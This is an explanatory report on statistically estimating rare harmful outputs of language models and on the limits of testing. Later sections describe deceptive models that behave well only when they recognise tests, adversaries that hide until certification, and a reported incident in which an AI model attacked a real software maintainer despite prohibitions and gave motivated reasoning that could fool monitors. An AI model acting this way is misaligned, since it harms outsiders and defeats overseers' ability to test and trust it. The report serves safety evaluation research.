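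*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Rico Angell and colleagues, applies this method to five open models trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers first measured how much harmful behavior is missed by checking only one answer per query. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. The 74% figure depends heavily on how accurately the judge labels answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the queries even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

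Angell and colleagues then made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refused less often, and blended this version with the original to keep the two similar. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no harm.

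They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query and left out the queries where ordinary sampling had found no harm. The check therefore reveals little about how accurate the estimates are for harms much rarer than one in 10,000. For one query, the method gave a harm probability of 5 in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

The wording of a query also affects the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful query. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated harm probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. When 100 queries were sampled 100 times each, the share of queries that produced a harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst paraphrase.

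### When the unsafe version misses a kind of harm

Importance sampling replaces the missing data with the assumption that the unsafe version produces all the important kinds of harm reasonably often. If it doesn't, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error bar may not reflect this.

Suppose a model produces one kind of catastrophic output once in a million answers and another kind 9 times in a million. The unsafe version produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 answers. If every output of a given kind has the same importance weight, a developer who draws 1,000 samples from the unsafe version will typically miss the second kind and report a rate of one in a million, with a standard error of 3%, when the true rate is ten in a million.

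The method is still correct on average. About one developer in 100 will draw an output of the second kind, whose large weight raises the estimate to about 900 in a million. The other 99 will get a precise-looking answer that is far too low.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how often this happens. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to measure accurate rates for simple behaviours such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They then tried many ways of making the model show these behaviours more often, and used 960 samples from each altered version to estimate the original model's rate.

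The number of samples an accurate estimate needs is roughly

e^D / Q(harm),

where Q(harm) is how often the altered version shows the behaviour, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's examples of the behaviour to the altered version's. When 960 samples were enough by this formula, the typical estimate was only about 7% too low. But 960 were enough for only 1,394 of the 4,968 altered versions that showed the behaviour often enough to qualify. The rest mostly gave underestimates, which were larger when the formula called for more samples.

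A developer cannot easily use this formula as a check, because calculating D requires real examples of the harm from the original model. Training a good unsafe version requires them too. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, an event with probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, so each example of a one-in-a-million harm would take about a million runs to find.

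Xun and colleagues got their most accurate estimates by training the model on real examples of the behaviour, but even with millions of responses to learn from, these estimates were wrong by a factor of about four on average. The best methods based on written instructions needed far fewer resources but were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Adjusting activations, as Angell and colleagues did, failed to produce the behaviour in even 10% of responses on 9 of the 21 tasks. It always worked for swearing but never for goblins. The method may work better for refusal, but a developer would need evidence of that for each kind of harm.

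### From an estimate to a bound or a bet

Importance sampling gives a point estimate. To turn it into an upper bound with coverage, the developer needs to know something about the harmful outputs that never appeared in the sample.

Suppose the developer could show that, on the stated population of queries, the unsafe version is at least 300 times as likely as the original to cause a catastrophe. If the unsafe version answered 10,000 queries without causing one, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, and therefore that the original's is below the target of one in a million. Under the same assumption, the developer could use those 10,000 queries to bet against the claim that the original fails on at least one query in a million, and would multiply its stake by 20.

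The factor of 300 is hard to establish because measuring it directly would require the original model's failure rate, which is what the developer is trying to find. The developer could measure the factor for a more common harm and assume that it also applies to catastrophes, but the goblins are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

A Bayesian has to put a probability on the same doubt. If the estimated failure rate is 1 in a million, and the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the unsafe version missed a kind of harm that occurs 9 times in a million, the expected failure rate is 1.9 in a million.

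Showing that a model is dangerous requires fewer assumptions than showing that it is safe. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most one in a million. An evaluator draws random queries from the stated population, samples responses from an unsafe version of the model, and estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. If the claim is true, the estimate will average at most one in a million, and missing a kind of harm only lowers that average. The estimate divided by one in a million is therefore an e-value, so an estimate of 20 in a million is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. The evaluator only has to choose the unsafe version before drawing the samples and trust the judge that labels responses as harmful.

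The judge's false alarms matter more as the target gets stricter. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 100,000, then with enough samples the estimate would be at least one in 100,000, however rare real catastrophes are.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Some methods do without an unsafe version by dividing a rare event into several more common steps. A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. An evaluator can draw some samples, keep the 10% closest to the harm, generate variations on those, keep the closest 10% again, and so on.

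In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach without access to the models' weights. They measured how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models wrote extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They could estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 queries. Outside evaluators could therefore study some rare behaviours that developers would otherwise have to measure internally.

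However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution that the researchers built by turning random numbers into strings of tokens (words and word fragments). Changing the distribution changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but that nobody should read them as rates in real use.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the harm. Answer length is one such score, since a long answer is a step towards a very long one. Many catastrophes have no such score. Xun and colleagues point out that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. If a catastrophe can happen without passing through intermediate stages, the evaluator may discard the samples that would have led to it.

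Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to unfinished answers. They sample only from the original model but devote more of their sampling to unfinished answers that the model's internal activations suggest are likely to become harmful. This improved on ordinary sampling in their safety tests, but it depends on the activations being informative about later harm.

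An estimate with an error bar still depends on these assumptions. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted methods from physics to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. They calculated confidence intervals by the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the outputs already collected and measures how much the estimate varies. These intervals reflect chance variation among the outputs found, but any kind of output missing from the collection will also be missing from every resample.

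### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even knowing the exact risk from each tested query would not settle the developer's claim, because the failure rate also depends on untested queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, extrapolates from the highest values in a sample to higher ones that nobody has seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic. For each query, they estimated the elicitation probability r, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score:

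ψ = −ln(−ln r).

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assumed that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and converted the result back into a probability.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 100,000. If the line continues, one query in a million will have an elicitation probability above about 0.13%. The developer can make this forecast without having seen any harmful query nearly that risky.

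Jones and colleagues tested the method on simulated attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, the figure was 72%.

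The average error over all sizes was a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

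They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during a whole deployment, which is closer to what the developer wants to know. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because many small risks add up. Their forecasts used 1,000 queries to predict deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries, and were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

### What the extrapolation assumes

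Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers may adjust their queries to it.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss an important kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that forecasts may then be much too low. In the earlier example, one query in 10,000 concerned a pathogen. A test of 1,000 queries would probably include none of these, so the fitted line would describe only the other subjects. A deployment of a million queries would include about 100 pathogen queries.

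The tail also may not follow a straight line. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the general theory, in which a shape parameter γ determines how quickly extreme values become rare. The line is straight when γ is zero. The table shows how the 1,000-query example changes when we keep the two observed points and vary only γ.

| Shape (γ) | Elicitation probability that one query in a million exceeds |
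|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 7% |

We cannot tell from ten scores which row is right, because an estimate of γ from ten observations has a standard error of about 0.3. Weighting the rows equally would give an average of 2.4%, nearly all of it from the last row.

The result is therefore a model-based forecast with no coverage guarantee, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges to future work. A Bayesian would need a prior over the shape of the tail and a probability that the test missed a dangerous kind of query. A bettor can use the forecast more directly if the developer publishes it before release. If the developer forecasts a 5% chance of at least one catastrophe in the first 100,000 queries, a sceptic who stakes 1 on a catastrophe at those odds will have 20 if one occurs.

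Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without assuming a shape for the tail. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The forecasts were reliable on an easy test. The researchers randomly split 7,725 paraphrases into two groups and used one to forecast the other, which was only 2.3 times as large. Paraphrases of the same query could appear in both groups. Without an assumption about the tail of the distribution, the formula cannot forecast a risk higher than that of the worst query already tested.

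### Lower bounds from a partial search

A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers to a query form a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search part of this tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities.

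If the search finds two separate harmful answers, with probabilities of 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the chance of harm on that query is at least 4 in 10 million. The researchers use the model's internal activations to guess which branches are worth exploring. A bad guess wastes computation and lowers the bound but cannot make it false.

The method assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. The search can therefore stop as soon as an unfinished answer becomes harmful and count all its possible continuations together.

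With a budget of 1,000 tokens per search, the largest lower bound Nazeri and colleagues report is 1.34 in a million, for a query on which ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harm. Most of their bounds were far smaller. On another query, 8.6% of ordinary samples were harmful but the bound was only about 4 in a billion, so a correct lower bound can give almost no idea of the real risk.

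A partial search can prove danger, because each harmful answer it finds adds to the known probability of harm, but it can't prove safety while any unexplored branch might be harmful. To show that the probability of harm is below one in a million, the search would have to rule out harm in branches that account for at least 99.9999% of the probability. If a typical answer has 100 tokens with a probability of one half each, its probability is about 1 in 10^30, so the search would have to check roughly 10^30 answers. It can't save work by stopping partway through an answer that seems harmless, because the answer can become harmful later.

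Even proving that one query is dangerous may not refute the developer's claim. If that query makes up one in a million queries, a harm probability of 1.34 in a million adds only about one in a trillion to the failure rate. To refute the claim, the evaluator would have to add up such contributions over many queries.

The bound also depends on what counts as harm. In several of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any word from a list. For one question about bank robbery, the list included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal containing the word "gun" would count as harmful.

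If we accept the definition of harm, the proven lower bound on the harm probability is certain, unlike a confidence interval. An evaluator can combine it with an upper bound from ordinary tests, so that a 95% interval starts at the proven bound instead of zero. A Bayesian can set the prior to zero below the bound. A game-theoretic tester doesn't need to bet against a claimed rate below the bound, because the claim is already known to be false.

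### When nobody can find the trigger

All these methods work best when a search can find at least some harmful outputs, or queries that come close to producing them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failures might be extremely rare in tests but become common when the world changes.

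The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies how to use a model's internal workings to estimate the risk of harms too rare for ordinary sampling. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods that do not depend on testing particular inputs. In principle, an evaluator could use them to estimate the risk from a trigger without identifying the trigger.

Wu and Hilton tested a simple version of this idea by estimating how often small models, with one to four layers, would give a particular rare token as their most likely next token. They compared two methods. In the first, importance sampling, they searched for inputs that produced the token. The second, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often they would reach values that produce the token. It needs no example of the rare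 event, but it assumes that the same distribution holds beyond the observed values.

Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and then returns an estimate of zero. That zero reflects a failed search, so it would not prove that a model is safe if a developer reported it as a failure rate.

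AISI lists finding better methods for Wu and Hilton's test problems as an open research question. It also asks whether a model contains enough information for an evaluator to construct situations where the model would misbehave.

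## Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

A model that waited until 2032 to misbehave would pass every earlier test because its behaviour depends on something the tests do not reproduce. Behaviour can also depend on the tests themselves, or on what people learn from them. Three kinds of adaptation each break a different assumption: testers may choose their next test after seeing earlier results, outsiders may search a released model for its worst input, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

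### Testers who follow their results

Evaluators often decide how much to test as they go. UK AISI's optstop tool keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing power, but the ordinary confidence bound assumes that the number of tests did not depend on the results.

Suppose a model fails just over once in a million queries. The developer runs 3 million queries and, if any of them fails, blames the settings, throws the batch away and runs another. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures. Within 14 batches, the developer is more likely than not to get such a batch and derive from it a false 95% upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. The model and the queries meet the formula's requirements, but the formula also assumes that the developer planned the test in advance and reported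 all of it, which is false here.

A posterior does not depend on why testing stopped, because Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the recorded results. The record must include the discarded batches, though, and with all 42 million queries in it, a flat prior would give an estimate close to the true failure rate. Bayesian analysis is harder when testers also choose the prompts. If they pursue prompts that resemble earlier failures, the results no longer come from the stated population, and the posterior is right only if the assessor has correctly modelled how failures on one kind of prompt predict failures on other kinds.

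Betting allows testers to adapt, but the developer with 14 batches would have to count the money lost on the first 13. A tester who picks the prompts still needs known selection probabilities to draw a conclusion about the prompts they didn't pick.

### Outsiders who search for the worst input

Suppose a model always produces a catastrophic output for one particular query, which makes up one in ten million test queries, and never does for any other. The failure rate p is one in ten million, a tenth of the target rate, and a large enough test would rightly support the developer's claim. After release, somebody finds the query and shares it. If 100 of the next million queries are copies of it, the failure rate in use is one in 10,000, a hundred times the target rate.

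The model and p have not changed, since p refers to the stated population, but the assumption that queries in use come from that population no longer holds. A confidence bound still covers p, and a posterior still describes reasonable beliefs about p, but neither now gives the chance that the next query ends in catastrophe. The developer's winnings from before release have the same limitation. However, a monitor that starts betting on failures after release keeps its guarantee against false alarms regardless of who writes the queries.

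The developer could instead make a claim about attackers. If 300 independent teams each spend a week attacking the model and all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the chance that a similar team would succeed. This claim is statistically valid but weak for a popular model. If 1,000 such teams attack it after release and each has a 1% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. To keep the chance of any success below about 5%, each team's chance would have to be below one in 20,000, and showing that would require about 60,000 teams to try and fail. Real attackers also share their discoveries and get better tools, so the teams in the test are an imperfect sample of later attackers.

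### A suspicion that clean tests cannot lower

When a model recognises tests, its results can mislead even if the test queries are a perfect sample of real ones, because we can no longer assume that the model is as likely to fail on a query in a test as on the same query in use.

Suppose an assessor gives a 99% chance that a model is safe and never fails, and a 1% chance that it is deceptive and misbehaves only when unobserved. Either kind of model is certain to pass every test, so the Bayes factor for a clean result is exactly 1. A clean result is therefore no evidence of safety, and the probability of deception stays at 1% however many tests the model passes.

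Real models would probably make mistakes. Let r be the share of tests that a deceptive model recognises, and m the chance that it misbehaves on a query when it does not recognise a test. It then fails a given test with probability (1 − r)m, and n clean tests multiply the odds that the model is deceptive by

[1 − (1 − r)m]^n.

If the model recognises 99.9% of tests and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't detect a test, it fails one test in 100,000. It has a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so passing them lowers the probability that the model behaves this way only from 1% to about 0.9%. The expected failure rate in use is then 0.9% of 1%, or about 90 in a million.

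To bring that expected rate down to the target of one in a million, the assessor would have to reduce the suspicion to 0.01%. The table shows how many clean tests that would take, depending on how well a deceptive model recognises tests.

| Tests recognised | Suspicion after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Practically zero | 460 |
| 90% | 0.00005% | 4,600 |
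| 99% | 0.4% | 46,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 460,000 |
| All | 1% | No number is enough |

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they treat each test as a separate chance to fool the model. Tests often share software, style and subject. If the model has a 99.9% chance of recognising the whole set and a 0.1% chance of recognising none of it, 10,000 clean results lower the suspicion only to 0.999%, and more tests from the same set will not lower it further. The assessor needs evidence that would look different in a deceptive model, perhaps from the model's internal workings.

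A coverage guarantee does worse here than the posterior because it cannot take into account the suspicion that the model recognises tests. The model that recognises 99.9% of tests has a real failure rate of 1%, but the developer's bound will nearly always be 3 in 10,000 or slightly higher. The bound is correct for behaviour in tests, but if we apply it to the model in use, a procedure that should err at most 5% of the time will err almost every time. Similarly, when the developer turned 1 into 20 by betting against a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, the winnings were evidence only about the queries in the test.

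### What remains possible after a certificate

A model or an attacker only has to hide until testing ends. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026), Inderjeet Singh of Fujitsu Research works out how much harm remains possible despite the testing.

An evaluator might test two copies of a system, one sound and one that an adversary can interfere with. If the adversary leaves its copy alone until the evaluator issues a certificate, any given set of observations up to that point is equally likely from either copy. The evaluator will therefore certify both copies equally often under any rule, even one that adapts to the results or relies on secret random choices.

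Suppose the evaluator certifies a sound system with probability at least 1 − γ, and the certificate permits H further uses that nobody inspects. If a use fails with probability p when the adversary does nothing and v when the adversary interferes, the expected number of extra failures is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ).

With a million uses, interference that causes failure 1% of the time, and an evaluator who certifies 95% of sound systems, the formula gives about 9,500 extra failures. The formula does not include the length of the test, so running ten million test queries instead of 10,000 would not reduce that number. Postponing the certificate does not help either if the same number of uninspected uses follows.

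The certificate is accurate about what happened in the test. Its error guarantee covers systems that fail often while the evaluator is watching, and this system does not. However, the theorem holds only under strict conditions. The inactive adversary must be indistinguishable from a sound system in everything the evaluator observes, must be able to see the certificate, and must keep its access after certification. There must also be no inspection of later use and no way to withdraw the certificate. Singh's adversary can be an outsider who tampers with a system's inputs, but a model that recognised tests perfectly would satisfy the same conditions.

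Singh simulated several adversaries. In one simulation, an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini carried out banking tasks while an automated adversary decided when to interfere. The evaluator issued a certificate after nine trials, and 11 of the 31 later trials ended in a security violation. This is a weak demonstration of hiding, since three of the first nine trials had already contained violations. The certificate ruled out only violation rates of 88% or more. Singh chose that figure as a diagnostic setting and does not propose it as a safety threshold.

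Another experiment with the same kind of agent isolates the effect of the interference. Singh continued each of 48 test histories that had earned certificates twice over the same four tasks, once with interference and once without. Violations occurred in 96 of the 192 tasks with interference and in none of the 191 that finished without it.

Keeping the certificate secret may not prevent such timing. In a further experiment, the adversary was a language model that saw neither the results nor the certificate. Before each task it received only a hint about whether testing was over, and the hints were right 80% of the time. Its average estimate of the chance that testing had ended was 7% during testing and 74% afterwards. When the hints were random, its estimate still rose from 14% to 49%, because it could guess from the time that had passed. Over eight uninspected tasks, it caused 2.07 violations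 on average with the informative hints and 1.41 with the random ones.

Continued monitoring removes one of the theorem's conditions. Singh's monitor bets on failures, spreads its bets over many possible failure rates, and shuts the system down permanently when its wealth reaches 20. In 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, violations fell from 12 per deployment to 3.8, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its current wealth. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without interference. Part of the drop in violations came from the system doing less, as it completed an average of 12 tasks instead of 24.

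In the running example, a monitor of this kind would shut the model down by its eleventh failure in a million uses, whatever the adversary did. That is far better than 9,500 failures, unless each failure is a catastrophe. Singh's general formula for the excess is useless here because it allows about 350,000 failures when the promised rate is one in a million.

### Telling a model that its target is real

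An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute gave researchers an unusual chance to compare what models say about a dangerous action with what they do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test on 28 July 2026. The tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

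During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the task to find out whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the target. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to the model's actions.

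With about four added facts, Mythos 5, when asked, answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. But even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The exact binomial method gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on the underlying attack rate, so these samples do not show that even a plain prohibition is reliable.

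Six of the seven models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

These replays show that a model can behave differently in tests and in use without being deceptive. Ten thousand correct answers to direct questions about harm can support a tight bound on the rate of wrong answers to such questions. But because they sample only direct questions, they provide little evidence about how the model behaves halfway through a long and difficult task.

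The replays also cast doubt on the assumption that the judge is correct. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave invalid reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid reasons for the opposite conclusion, and they interpret the pattern as "motivated reasoning" towards finishing the task. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find such excuses convincing, and Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic for this reason. If a judge makes the same mistake each time, running more tests does not correct the error.

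The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of two later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

The improvement is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. The newer models may be better behaved, or better at recognising this kind of test. Both explanations predict clean runs, so we cannot tell from clean runs which is right, as in the calculation with the 1% suspicion. UK AISI had the same difficulty in earlier tests of whether models would undermine safety research, where it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation.

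A low attack rate can also reflect how hard the attack is. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might deliver one in a setting where attacking was easier.

Recognising a test can also distort results in the other direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses to its actions as fabricated. A model may attack more readily when it classifies everything around it as fake, in which case the 32% overstates how often it would attack in a real setting. But models sometimes describe real surroundings as simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July, so Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in simulations as important evidence.

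All these rates come from cybersecurity challenges with safeguards switched off, so they are not estimates of how often the released products attack anyone. The explanations also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

### Staying calibrated against an opponent

Some guarantees survive an adaptive opponent, even in forecasting. However, no fixed forecasting method can stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so the event always happens when its forecast is below 50% and never happens when its forecast is higher or equal.

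Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this in the 1990s by choosing each forecast partly at random. The opponent may know the method but has to choose the outcome without knowing the random draw. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits them with introducing this approach and notes that their guarantee concerned only the long run.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, reached a similar result without randomness by using the betting game. Before each forecast, Sceptic has to announce a stake S(p) for every forecast p that Forecaster might give, with a positive stake meaning a bet on the event and a negative one a bet against it. After the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, Sceptic's wealth changes by

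S(p) × (y − p).

If there is a forecast at which Sceptic would stake nothing, Forecaster announces it, and Sceptic's wealth stays the same. If Sceptic would bet on the event at every forecast, Forecaster announces 100%, and if Sceptic would always bet against it, Forecaster announces 0%. Neither bet can make money. As long as the stake changes smoothly with the forecast, one of these moves is always available, so Forecaster can prevent Sceptic's wealth from ever growing, whatever the opponent does. Choosing a Sceptic who would profit from poor calibration therefore makes the forecasts calibrated.

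Against the opponent who reacts to the 50% line, these forecasts move towards 50%. They are still on the wrong side every time, but by too little for anyone with limited precision to detect.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as correcting past mistakes rather than seeing into the future. The simplest version in the paper, which only has to match the average forecast to the overall frequency, repeats the last outcome. Suppose 10,000 queries include one catastrophe, at query 5,000. The forecaster gives a probability of 100% to query 5,001 and zero to every other query. Its average forecast is one in 10,000, which matches the observed frequency. Yet it gave the actual catastrophe no chance and then predicted another that never came.

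Stricter kinds of calibration rule out such forecasts, but their guarantees take much longer to become useful. For many of them, the permitted error after T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. It is roughly one percentage point after 10,000 forecasts and reaches one in a million after about a trillion.

Calibration also puts no limit on the number of failures. If an attacker makes a model fail on half of all queries, a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of failure every time is perfectly calibrated. Vovk and colleagues call calibration necessary but far from sufficient for good forecasts, because a forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring everything known about each case.

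### Inspecting real use at random

A developer can still get a valid sample by drawing it from real use. The model answers every query, and the developer then randomly selects which answers an inspector will examine. The model can't tell in advance which answers will be selected, so a model that behaves well only under inspection would have to behave well all the time.

If the developer draws n answers independently at random from a given month and the inspector finds no failures among them, the 95% upper bound on the share of that month's answers that were failures is about 3/n. This holds even if failures came in clusters, attackers wrote half of the queries or the developer changed the model halfway through the month, because the random sampling provides the independence that the formula needs. The bound covers only that month, since attackers may discover something new in the next one.

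Inspecting randomly selected real uses also makes the suspicion of deception testable. Suppose again that a deceptive model would misbehave on 1% of real uses. In the earlier calculation, reducing the suspicion from 1% to 0.01% took 460,000 clean tests if the model recognised 99.9% of them as tests. The same reduction takes 460 clean results from randomly selected real uses. A bettor can also use the inspected answers to settle bets about the whole month, and carry the winnings forward to test a claim that covers several months.

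This works only if the draw stays unpredictable until the answer is final. Singh analyses a similar scheme with randomly chosen checks and warns that a random-number generator does not keep the checks secret if an attacker can reconstruct its starting value. The log of answers must also be complete and safe from tampering, and the inspector must be able to recognise a failure. The developer may inspect suspicious answers more often than others, using the same weighting that lets a bettor choose prompts unevenly.

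Election officials use the same idea in risk-limiting audits. After machines count the votes, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop once they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won, and otherwise go on to a full hand count. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

Betting methods suit election audits because officials may want to stop at any time. In an election with two candidates, the auditor bets against the claim that the reported winner got no more than half of the votes. If the reported share is 55%, a bet tuned to that share multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.1 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the other candidate. If the reported share is correct, wealth grows from 1 to 20 after about 600 ballots on average. If the reported winner actually lost,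 the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even if somebody hacked the counting machines with full knowledge of the audit procedure.

A random audit of paper ballots can protect against a hacker who controls only the voting machines, because voters have marked the ballots before officials draw the sample and the hacker cannot change them in response. An AI system's logs should likewise be fixed before auditors draw the sample. Elections are easier to audit, however, because distinguishing a 55% vote share from 50% takes only hundreds of ballots. Distinguishing a failure rate below one in a million from a higher one takes about 3 million inspected answers, even when they are selected at random.

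### A harm that happens once

Random inspection works by finding some of a large number of failures and inferring the rest. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses and the developer inspects a random 10,000 of them, the developer has a 99% chance of missing the failure. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the developer would have to inspect 95% of the uses.

An inspector may also find a failure too late to prevent the harm. An election audit can correct a wrong result before the loser takes office, but an inspector who reads a log after a catastrophe can only explain what happened. The bound on the month's failure rate would still be accurate, and a developer with one catastrophe in a million answers would have met a target of one in a million.

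Inspection can prevent a one-off harm only if it happens before the action takes effect. If the developer holds back a random 5% of actions for review, a single dangerous action has a 95% chance of going through. The chance of catching an attack is higher if the harm requires several visible steps. The institute's simulated attacks typically went through five stages. If each stage were one action, reviewing 5% of actions would give a 23% chance of catching at least one of them. With 100 steps, the chance would be over 99%.

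If a harm takes only one step, a developer has to check every action that could cause it, and cannot use past frequencies to show that the check will catch a real attempt. A confidence bound can describe how often the check catches staged attempts, and a posterior can combine that evidence with a judgement about whether a real attempt would look similar.

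## How developers and reviewers state their confidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine test results and monitoring records with judgements about what the model might do when nobody is checking. Some published arguments include a probability for their conclusion, while others use words such as "low" and "unlikely".

### Putting a probability on a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case whose top claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and the second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The top claim is either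 true or false, so a decision-maker still needs to know how likely it is to be true.

Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers check the argument's logic and look for "defeaters", specific doubts that could undermine it. Reviewers can then assign a probability to each lowest-level claim and combine these into a probability for the top claim. That probability is a degree of belief, as in Bayesian statistics.

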